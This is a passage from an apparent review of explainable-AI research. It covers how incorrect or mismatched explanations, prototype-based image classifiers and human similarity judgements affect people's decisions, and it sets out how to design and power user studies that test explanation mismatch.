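An overlapping team tested incorrect explanations with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had 136 people identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's label and an explanation. The AI labeled six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and half of the explanations in each group were incorrect. Some participants saw written explanations, which counted as incorrect if they misdescribed the species the AI had named. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the training data, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one named.

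Incorrect explanations made people more likely to reject the AI's labels, whether the labels were right or wrong. For example, when the AI was wrong, experts who saw similar photographs kept their own right answers 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect and 29% if it was correct. People may have taken photographs of the wrong species as a warning, but an unreliable one, because explanations could be just as wrong when the label was right.

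Overall, the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on joint accuracy. With an AI that is right half the time, lost good advice and avoided bad advice can roughly cancel out. The averages for non-experts were less encouraging:

| Non-experts' accuracy with the AI | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

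The formula suggests this is because rejecting a wrong label helps only if a person knows the right answer. Non-experts rarely did, as they could name only 6–8% of the birds alone, compared with 46–48% for experts. When non-experts rejected a right label, they nearly always got the answer wrong. This is an interpretation of the averages, since the study did not find that expertise significantly changed the effect of incorrect explanations on joint accuracy.

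### Should an aid think like its users?

If unfamiliar reasoning harms decisions, people should do better with a system that reasons as they do. Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Should recommendation agents think like people?* (2006), using online shopping agents that rank products for a customer. In two experiments, people made better choices when the agent either gave similar weight to each product attribute or seemed to use a similar decision strategy. When the agent was completely unlike them, they did no better than with a randomly ordered list, and sometimes worse.

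Shopping is a special case, so this is weaker support for matching than it looks. A good choice of laptop depends on what the buyer wants, so an agent with different priorities is in effect giving inaccurate advice. That advice could easily be worse than chance. For example, if light laptops tend to have short battery lives, a list sorted by weight puts the worst options first for someone who cares about battery life. But a fetus's age does not depend on what the sonographer values, and a model may estimate it well by a method she would never use. The result for decision strategies is closer to explanation mismatch, but the researchers measured how similar the strategies seemed to shoppers.

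How much people want an advisor like themselves also depends on what they want it to do. Park and colleagues asked participants which chatbot they would consult about a dilemma, then which one they would use for new tasks. Preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons to one that shared both their reasons and their decision. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% for acting on their behalf.

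Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) compared preferences with accuracy in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They first learned which cases people find hard by having 305 people judge whether people in photographs were over 21, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They then built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Human-like aids erred on the cases most people got wrong, "anti human-like" aids erred on the cases most people got right, and a third kind erred on random cases. Another 596 people each made 50 judgements, answering before and after seeing advice from one of the aids.

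| | Human-like aid | Anti-human-like aid |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Person took the opposing advice | 43% | 26% |
| Person switched to the aid's answer, as a share of all decisions | 11% | 15% |

People rated the human-like aids as more useful, predictable and accurate than the anti-human-like aids, although they were no more accurate. People were also more willing to change an answer when a human-like aid disagreed with it. But the anti-human-like aids disagreed with people more than twice as often, so they changed more answers overall and raised people's accuracy slightly more. This difference in accuracy was only just significant and came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence that anti-human-like aids are better. The study does show that people can prefer one aid to another that helps them at least as much.

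The formula accounts for this result. A human-like aid is right mostly where people are already right, so its good advice can correct few mistakes. An anti-human-like aid is right where people tend to be wrong, and makes its mistakes on cases people find easy. The researchers' estimates imply that when this aid disagreed with people, they accepted 36% of its right advice and 12% of its wrong advice, compared with 47% and 34% for the human-like aid. Because they still rejected most of this good advice, they fell further short of the accuracy they could have reached with the aid's help than they did with the human-like aid.

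None of these aids explained its advice, so the similarity was in the pattern of errors, not in any reasoning shown to users. A model can make errors on the same cases as its users for entirely different reasons, and it can give explanations that look familiar to them while making very different mistakes.

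## Checking whether people see the similarity the model sees

A prototype-based explanation is little use to someone who, like the birdwatcher described earlier, can't see the resemblance it displays. A mismatch is harder to notice when the person does see a resemblance, but for a different reason than the model's. Two patches of skull may look alike to a sonographer because of the curve of the bone, while the model scored them as similar because of the brightness of the scan.

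### Why an accurate classifier may not share people's sense of similarity

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a ProtoPNet should rate two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They say a displayed match is meaningful only if the model's similarity rating has the same basis as the person's. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the vectors used to compute the similarity scores, and those vectors come from an ordinary, opaque neural network.

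Training a network to classify images does not ensure that the similarity it computes matches the similarity people see, because it can use any feature that separates the classes, whether or not a person can see it. For example, if every photograph of one species came from the same camera, the network could treat those photographs as similar because of the camera's noise. The matched patches might still both show a wing, and a viewer would naturally assume that the wing was the reason for the match.

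Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether image parts that bird-identification networks score as similar also look similar to people, and the reverse. In one experiment, they changed pixels in correctly classified photographs by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice, to try to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change and the stomach after it, with an even higher score. The network still named the right species. The researchers moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs with one network and 93% with another.

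Noise like this has to be designed, so users are unlikely to encounter it by accident. In a more realistic second experiment, the researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if a dataset combined pictures from two sources. People can barely see the difference. When the researchers tested the networks on uncompressed photographs, similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The networks had been using traces of the compression, but their explanations showed only patches of the birds.

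Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of the first attack to about 30%, but lowered the networks' accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training photographs from every species made the scores steadier and kept accuracy at 75–78%.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that speckle in ultrasound images could have similar effects, and they warn about differences in device and zoom. The sonographers' images varied in zoom, which could have caused some of the odd matches, but nobody has tested that.

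Vision transformers, which now underlie many image classifiers, pass information between all the patches of an image, so the evidence may not come from the patch on display. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) erased individual parts of bird photographs and found that between 62% and 108% of the evidence five existing models assigned to those parts remained. Someone comparing a prototype with its matched patch in such a model may be looking for the resemblance in the wrong place.

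### Asking people about the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, with 50 online workers each, to measure how people respond to explanations of image classifiers. They tested two methods that produce heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two that use prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree follows a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a particular prototype is present in the image.

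In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and picked the right one. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that people had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge. These are the results for photographs of birds:

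| Method | Believed a right prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right one of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

When the studies with everyday objects are included, people found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They picked the right prediction out of four about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. ProtoPNet did somewhat better than these averages, since people believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones.

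Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the patch it had matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06).

The result for ProtoPNet is less clear than Kim and colleagues suggest. They report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and take the lack of statistical significance as a sign of a gap between the similarity the model sees and the similarity people see. But the p-values (0.49 and 0.12) imply that each correlation is based on only about ten data points, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.63 to be significant. The paper's wording also implies that a negative correlation means agreement, in which case −0.52 may reflect moderate agreement.

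Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, think HIVE's questions were flawed, mainly because people mean different things by the points on a rating scale. This matters for the 0.06 correlation, because noisy ratings pull any correlation toward zero. They also object that HIVE marked each patch with a rectangle, which can include part of the bird when the model was responding to the background. HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although ProtoPNet uses the scores to choose between classes. It covered only two prototype methods, on one set of images.

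Davoodi and colleagues therefore asked for choices instead of ratings and outlined the exact region that had produced each match. They trained six prototype classifiers on birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. To measure similarity, they showed online workers who had passed a qualification test two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it had matched. Workers said whether the regions were alike in the first pair, the second, both or neither. In other tasks, they judged whether a prototype by itself marked a sensible part of the animal or car, and tried to identify the class the model had predicted.

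| Method | Prototype makes sense | Matched region looks similar | People guessed the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

For every method, people accepted less than half of the matches, so the gap does not seem to be an artefact of HIVE's rating scale. The percentages may be a little low, because workers always judged two pairs together and could have rejected a mediocre match when the other was better. But the first two columns can differ widely, as with TesNet, where people understood nearly all of the prototypes and still rejected most of the matches.

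The high scores in the last column do not show that people saw the resemblances. Workers saw a class number and a strength for each of the ten leading prototypes, so they could have added up the strengths without looking at the pictures. The researchers also left out images for which ten prototypes did not reproduce the model's prediction.

### Training a model on people's similarity judgements

People can reject a model's matches and still make good decisions. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on whether the gap harms decisions, because they changed which examples people saw and measured the effect on accuracy. They used whole images, not patches, and tested people on telling butterflies from moths and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones.

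The researchers first collected similarity judgements as triplets. An online worker saw a reference image above two candidates and chose the candidate that looked more similar to the reference. For butterflies and moths, 80 workers judged 50 triplets each. For the X-rays, 100 workers judged 20 each, because a pilot had shown that these comparisons were more tiring.

Liu and colleagues then trained a network on the correct labels and the triplets together, by minimising a combined loss:

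loss = λ × Σ −log p(correct label) + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

The first sum runs over the labelled images and is the usual loss for a classifier. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability.

The second sum runs over the triplets, and d is the distance between two images in the network's internal representation. A triplet adds nothing to the loss if the image the worker chose is at least 1 closer to the reference than the rejected image. For example, if the distances are 2 for the chosen image and 5 for the rejected one, then 2 − 5 + 1 is −2, so the penalty is 0. If the distances are 4 and 4.5, the order is right but the margin is too small, and the penalty is 0.5. If they are 5 and 2, the network places the rejected image closer to the reference, contrary to the worker's choice, and the penalty is 4.

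The number λ sets the balance between learning to predict labels and learning similarity. At 1, the network is an ordinary classifier, and at 0 it learns only similarity and cannot predict labels. The researchers used 0.5 and called the result a human-compatible representation.

Liu and colleagues reject the simpler option of leaving the classifier alone and using a second network to find examples that people consider similar, because showing those examples would be "persuasion rather than justification". The examples would be plausible but unfaithful, since they would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its prediction.

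To check whether the triplets helped only by giving the network more information about the labels, the researchers ran a simulation with fictional insects and a simulated person whose sense of similarity they controlled. With examples from an ordinary classifier, the simulated person was 89.7% accurate. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when the researchers made triplets from the labels alone, treating images of the same class as more similar. It rose to 96.0% with triplets based on the simulated person's own judgements, even when both candidates always belonged to the same class, so that the judgements gave no information about the labels.

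In the main experiment, people classified new images with the help of two training images, one from each class. These were the nearest images according to the ordinary classifier, the nearest according to the human-compatible network, or random ones, depending on the condition. Each condition had 30 participants for the butterfly and moth images.

| Task | Ordinary classifier's examples | Random examples | Human-compatible examples |
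|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and moths | 60.5% | 77.5% | 95.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 63.8% | 65.9% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifiers were over 97% accurate on both tasks, but their examples were no more useful than random ones for X-rays (p = 0.39) and much worse than random ones for butterflies and moths (p = 0.000003). Human-compatible examples were clearly more useful than the ordinary classifiers' examples on both tasks.

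In a further condition, people saw the same nearest example from the predicted class, but the furthest example from the other class instead of the nearest. With the ordinary classifier, this raised accuracy on butterflies and moths from 60.5% to 79.5%. That classifier was nearly always right, so the example that changed was nearly always from the wrong class. The lower accuracy therefore probably came from showing people moths that looked too much like the butterfly they were classifying, or butterflies that looked too much like the moth. Liu and colleagues do not recommend choosing examples this way, because it pushes people toward the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

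This would also explain why people who compared the two networks' same-class examples side by side chose the human-compatible network's example as more similar only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths (95% confidence interval 50 to 56%). For X-rays the figure was 52%, which could easily be chance. If the new examples from the right class were hardly better, most of the 35-point gain must have come from less misleading examples of the wrong class. The sonographers' display showed only prototypes that supported the predicted age, so making the model judge similarity more as they do might have helped much less than these results suggest.

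Participants also never saw the classifier's predictions, so the experiment did not measure how better-matched examples affect trust or reliance. Anyone who had copied the classifier would have scored about 97%. Both the participants and the workers who judged the triplets were lay people. Radiologists may disagree with them about which X-rays look alike, so a network trained on lay judgements could suit radiologists worse than an ordinary one.

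### Prototype models from 2026

The models in these studies are several years old, so their scores are not a guide to current models. Several teams tested newer prototype methods with people in 2026.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people see the same similarity as the model. Its method learns prototypes from a general-purpose vision network without using class labels, and assigns every location in an image to exactly one prototype. In the study, 120 people saw the image patches that best represented a prototype, then a new image with four marked regions. They had to say which region the model had matched to the prototype, or answer "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with a 2023 method called PIP-Net, and about 52% with another called CFM. Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

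This is progress, but people still missed almost a third of the matches, and on birds DisParQ was not significantly better than PIP-Net (65.0% against 63.6%). Learning without class labels may have helped DisParQ, given what Hoffmann and colleagues found, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CFM also learns without them and came last.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create pictures of what a classifier responds to, instead of taking patches from its training data. In the user study, people had to distinguish an explanation based on the classes the model favoured from one based on random classes. They succeeded 73% of the time on everyday objects, compared with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods. The researchers do not report how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

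Tomczyk and colleagues built a model in which each part's evidence comes only from that part, and gave 33 people HIVE's four-way task with photographs of birds. People picked the right species 43.4% of the time with the new model and 39.4% with an older prototype model, ProtoViT. If people gave 99 answers for each model, as the percentages suggest, the difference is four answers. The new model classifies birds with 92% accuracy and gives more faithful explanations, but people still scored close to the 40% that Kim and colleagues reported.

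Prototypes can still be informative in other ways. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 25 people who saw prototypes for an AI agent driving a simulated racing car with 25 who saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, without raising their reported confidence.

Other developers don't test similarity with people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) acknowledges that human judgements would be the ideal way to evaluate the similarity of prototypes, but uses two automatic measures because they are easier to apply at scale. These measures are designed to track human perception, so they are reasonable for comparing many versions of a model during development, but they can't show whether a particular group of specialists would accept the matches. In a related case, Kim and colleagues found that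 standard automatic scores for heatmaps had almost no relationship with people's confidence in the predictions.

### A check to run before deployment

A designer can adapt the triplet question to test a finished model. Nobody has validated the following procedure as a whole, and it has no established pass mark.

1. Take new cases like those the users will see, including some that the model gets wrong. For each, use a patch that the explanation would display as the reference.
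2. Choose two prototypes as candidates, one of which the model scores as more similar to the reference. In half of the triplets, take both from the same class, so that people can't answer by recognising the class. In the other half, take one from the right class and one from a wrong class, because lookalikes from the wrong class seem to have done the damage in Liu and colleagues' experiment.
3. Ask the intended users which candidate looks more like the reference. Hide the prediction, the class names and the scores, and vary which candidate appears on the left.
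4. Get answers from several people for each triplet, and include a few with an obvious answer to catch anyone who is not paying attention.
5. Calculate how often the users' choices agree with the model's scores, and how often they agree with one another.

The wording of the question matters because similarity depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected treating similarity as a distance, partly because people may find A more like B than B is like A. A sonographer might group two skulls together when judging age but separate them when looking for a malformation. The question should therefore name the task: "Which of these looks more like the top image, for the purpose of judging the fetus's age?"

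*AlignFace* (2026), which used triplets to study the similarity of faces, is a useful example of how to collect the answers. It excluded triplets with fewer than three ratings, whole sessions in which someone failed an attention check, and triplets on which people were divided, with 30–70% choosing either face. Excluding divided triplets makes sense for training data, but in a check before deployment it would hide the cases where users can't agree on what looks similar. A separate group in the same project judged similarity on one attribute at a time, which could help a designer find out why users and the model disagree.

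The score to compute is

triplet agreement = answers that chose the candidate the model scored as more similar ÷ all answers

Guessing gives 50%. Suppose five sonographers each judge 200 triplets, and 620 of their 1,000 answers agree with the model:

| Triplets | Agreement with the model | Agreement between two sonographers |
|---|---|---|
| Same age (100) | 68% | 74% |
| Different ages (100) | 56% | 82% |
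| All (200) | 62% | 78% |

These invented figures would be a bad sign. On triplets from the same age, the model's choices match the sonographers' almost as often as the sonographers' choices match each other. On triplets from different ages, the sonographers still largely agree with each other, but the model's agreement with them is close to chance, so its explanations may present patches from the wrong age as close matches. With 100 triplets, the margin of error is up to 10 points either way, and a designer who needs a more precise estimate should add more triplets before adding more people. If the sonographers had also disagreed with one another, the patches might be too small or unclear for anyone to compare.

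Users can agree with the model that two patches are similar, but for different reasons. The networks that relied on JPEG compression could have passed this test, because their matched patches looked alike. A designer can check for such hidden features without recruiting anyone, by saving the test images at a different compression level or using scans of the same patient from another machine. The designer then counts how often the leading prototypes change. If they change often when the images look the same to a sonographer, the model is using something she can't see.

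## Testing the explanation separately from the prediction

A check like this can show that users reject the model's matches, but not that the mismatch harms their decisions. To test for that harm, researchers need to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. None of the experiments described so far included every condition this requires.

### Why prediction only is the right comparison

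An explanation normally comes with a prediction, so comparing people who get both with people who get neither mixes the effects of the two. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that this comparison can be misleading. They asked 300 online workers to predict either whether defendants would reoffend or whether people had high incomes. A third of the workers had no help, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule explaining it.

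On the income task, people who saw explanations were significantly more accurate than people without help (p < 0.001), but so were people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01). The two groups with AI help did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). The researchers note that without the prediction-only group, they could have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement. On the reoffending task, neither kind of help made a significant difference. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit or harm from explanations.

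Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, made the same comparison with far fewer people. Nine participants saw bars showing how each fact about a person had affected an income prediction, and nine saw only the prediction. When the AI's prediction differed from their first answer, the two groups switched to it about equally often (p = 0.66). Final accuracy did not differ significantly either. Nine people per group is too few to rule out even a large effect. The researchers also recruited the explanation group separately, for a second experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

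A prediction-only condition can also show when explanations help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with an AI that gave either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each type of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined recommendation and by 3.8 points with separate ones. Only the 3.8-point gain was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.042).

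### The four conditions

A test of the mismatch hypothesis needs four conditions:

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| User alone | How accurate users are without help, and so whether following the model would improve their decisions |
| Prediction only | The effect of the prediction, when compared with the user alone |
| Prediction with the existing explanation | The effect of the explanation, when compared with prediction only |
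| Prediction with an equally faithful explanation in the users' terms | The effect of the mismatch, when compared with the existing explanation |

The first three conditions can show that an explanation makes decisions worse, but not why. The explanation might not match the way people decide, it might be badly laid out, or it might just add to what people have to read. The fourth condition changes the explanation's reasoning and keeps everything else as similar as possible, including length, layout and the amount of training people get.

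The two explanations have to be equally faithful to the model because people might prefer a familiar explanation even if it is wrong about how the model works. For example, researchers could replace a matched patch of skull with the words "skull thickness", but only if changing the thickness in the image changes the model's estimate about as much as altering the patch does.

Sometimes a model doesn't use any cue that its users would recognise, so no explanation of it can match the way they decide. Researchers would then need a second model that uses the same cues as the users. They should test people only on cases where both models make the same prediction, because otherwise any difference in people's accuracy could come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

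### Running the study

Each participant should complete every condition in a random order, with different but equally difficult cases in each. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design with 86 intensive-care doctors, who chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For some patients the doctors had no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with the five features that had contributed most to them. The researchers varied the order and showed the same patient to different doctors under different conditions, so practice or an easy patient was unlikely to favour one condition.

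The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice. Adding an explanation made the average shift 85 ml per hour, so the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. The study could not measure accuracy because experts do not agree on the correct doses.

Even when the order of sessions is random, someone who has seen a poor explanation may stay suspicious of the model in a later prediction-only session. Researchers can check for this by looking separately at participants who had the prediction-only session first.

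Participants should do the prediction-only condition twice, with different cases. The change between the two sessions shows how much people vary when the display stays the same, which the sonographer study could not measure. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 3.5 days between the two prediction-only sessions and 4.3 days when an explanation is added. If the two sources of variation are independent, the explanation's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of √(4.3² − 3.5²), or 2.5 days. If both figures were 4.3 days, there would be no sign that the explanation helped some people and harmed others.

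A study needs enough right and wrong predictions to measure how people respond to each. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI was 87% accurate at spotting deception and people were 51% accurate. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

If a study includes more wrong predictions than the model normally makes, its overall average doesn't apply to normal use. Suppose an explanation raises participants' accuracy by 10 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 4 points when the model is right. In a study with equal numbers of each, participants' accuracy would rise by 3 points. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it would fall by 2.6 points. Researchers should weight the two results by how often the model is right and wrong in normal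 use. They should also avoid showing so many errors that participants learn to distrust a good model. Zhang and colleagues compromised by choosing equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, which lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% to 75%.

**Mismatch.** Researchers should measure this directly, using cues that participants name before they see any explanation. A simple score for each case is

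mismatch = 1 − (cues in both the user's reasoning and the explanation ÷ cues in either)

If a sonographer names skull shape, bone hardening and the appearance of the brain, and the explanation includes skull shape and scalp thickness, the two lists share one of four cues, so the mismatch is 0.75. Nobody has validated this score, and it ignores how much weight each cue gets. For prototypes, triplet agreement would be a useful second measure.

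If mismatch causes harm, the same person should lose more accuracy on cases with higher mismatch scores. Those cases may also be harder, so researchers should compare the results with answers people give on the same cases when they see only the prediction.

Participants in every condition can rate how much mental effort the task took after every few cases. If the matched explanation works better but is also easier to use, the benefit may come from clarity rather than familiar reasoning.

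Current studies cover only part of this design. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded people's answers before and after they saw advice, but only five measured mental demand. Seven used a simulated AI, and 20 used novices. The review does not list explanation mismatch among the common measures.

### Evidence that can mislead

Many evaluations never measure decisions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI tested their claims about explainability on people. In many of those tests, people answered questions such as whether a method was explainable, "yes or no".

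Another common shortcut is a proxy task, in which people use an explanation to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the real one. In the proxy task, 183 people guessed whether an AI would judge that a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients.

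| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people preferred explanations that showed similar plates. In the real task, they preferred explanations that listed ingredients, even though these left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so people's preference was a poor guide mainly to how well they caught mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

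A proxy task may force people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. Thinking aloud may do the same. When 11 people thought aloud during the real task, eight preferred similar plates as explanations, as people had in the proxy task. Researchers who want to hear users' reasoning should therefore measure performance in a separate session.

Ratings of usefulness are also unreliable. The intensive-care doctors' ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's explained suggestions. Several doctors said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, which suggests a mismatch, but the explanations made little difference to the average dose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that the type of explanation affected how useful people found it (p = 0.013) but had no significant effect on reliance or trust. The sonographers'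 ratings did correlate with their changes in accuracy, so ratings may sometimes be informative, but they can't replace measuring performance.

Confidence can mislead in the same way. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people saw a question, then the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and did not change after the explanation (p = 0.96). Their average confidence stayed about the same after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

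People may also barely look at the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether students would drop out of university. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

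The 87% figure is probably an overestimate of how often people ignore explanations. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. A better check would use a case where the AI disagrees, or ask people afterwards to recall what was in an explanation. If participants haven't read the explanations, a null result is weak evidence about mismatch.

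Recording participants' first answers lets researchers identify these disagreements, but it may also change how participants behave. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. If the real tool will show its prediction immediately, some participants in the study should see it immediately too.

Pay can affect how carefully people read. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with online workers. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a base payment. Zhang and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each correct answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. This gives online workers a reason to be accurate, but it can't reproduce a clinician's responsibility for a patient.

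### How many participants?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. When the same people take part in both conditions, the number needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

participants = 7.85 × (standard deviation of individual changes ÷ mean change to detect)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the sonographers' changes (mean 1.36 days, standard deviation 4.32), the formula gives a sample size of about 80. The sonographer study had ten participants, which gave it about a 15% chance of detecting a change of that size.

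Halving the change to be detected would quadruple the number of participants needed. The 1.4 days is an uncertain estimate from ten people, so it is better to choose the smallest change that would matter in practice and take the standard deviation from a pilot.

Using different people in each condition would require many more participants, because people differ in accuracy to begin with. Given the spread of average errors in the sonographer study, detecting the same 1.4-day difference would take about 260 people per group.

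Eighty participants are enough for one comparison, but testing the mismatch hypothesis requires at least two. The existing explanation has to be compared with the prediction alone and with the matched explanation. Splitting the 5% significance level between these comparisons raises the number of participants needed to about 96, if the changes vary by the same amount in both. Testing whether people with greater mismatch lose more accuracy requires about 85 participants if the correlation between mismatch and accuracy loss is 0.3, and more if it is weaker.

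Giving each person more cases makes that person's average more precise, but it isn't a substitute for recruiting more people. Buçinca and colleagues report that people were 74% accurate with explanations and 68% with predictions alone (p = 0.02). That test appears to treat about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the p-value is probably too small.

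Finding enough specialists is difficult. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, but nearly all used novices. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared clinicians working alone, with an AI's insulin doses, and with both doses and explanations. Those are the right first three conditions, but only eight clinicians took part. A team that can recruit only 20 sonographers could reliably detect only changes of about 2.9 days or more. It should report the range of effects consistent with its results, and not conclude from a non-significant result that the explanation is harmless.

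### Reading the results

When accuracy falls, people may have followed the model too little or too much overall, or they may have become worse at telling its good advice from its bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A simpler first step is to measure how often people switched to the model's prediction when it was right and how often they did so when it was wrong.

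Each change in the table below is relative to the prediction-only condition. The diagnoses are starting points and assume the study was large enough to detect the changes.

| Trust | Accuracy | Other results | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | People reject more right predictions, and the matched explanation prevents the loss with similar effort | Mismatch is causing under-reliance |
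| Down | Down | The matched explanation does equally badly | The cause is probably something both displays share, such as extra reading |
| Down | Up | People reject more wrong predictions | The explanation is exposing real errors, so the lower trust is justified |
| Down | Same | People reject more predictions, both right and wrong | Lost good advice and avoided bad advice are cancelling out |
| Up | Down | People accept more wrong predictions | The explanation is persuasive and is causing over-reliance |
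| Up | Up | People accept more predictions, both right and wrong | People are deferring to a model that is better than they are, without judging its advice any better |
| Same | Down | Effort is up, and people follow the model as often as before | The display is distracting people from their own judgement |
| Same | Same | People spend little time on the explanation and can't recall it | They are ignoring it, so the study hasn't tested mismatch |
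| Same on average | Same on average | Individual changes vary more than between the two prediction-only sessions | The explanation helps some people and harms others; mismatch is a plausible cause if those with higher scores do worse |

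## Deciding whether an explanation should match its users

Even if a trial shows that a mismatch makes users less accurate, matching the explanation to their reasoning may not be the right response. A designer can either build a model that uses the same evidence as her users and explain it faithfully, or keep the existing model and rewrite its explanations to sound familiar. Rewriting takes less work but can make the explanation unfaithful.

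### The case for matching

In a position paper, Keswani and colleagues call for changing the model so that it reasons as its users would if they had enough time and information, and reports this reasoning truthfully. They think some people and organisations may refuse to hand high-stakes decisions to any other kind of AI.

Much of the cited evidence is about people's willingness to delegate decisions to an AI. In one study, both lay people and military triage experts were more willing to hand over medical decisions if they thought the AI decided as they would. In another, specialists struggled to interpret explanations that didn't follow the reasoning of their own field.

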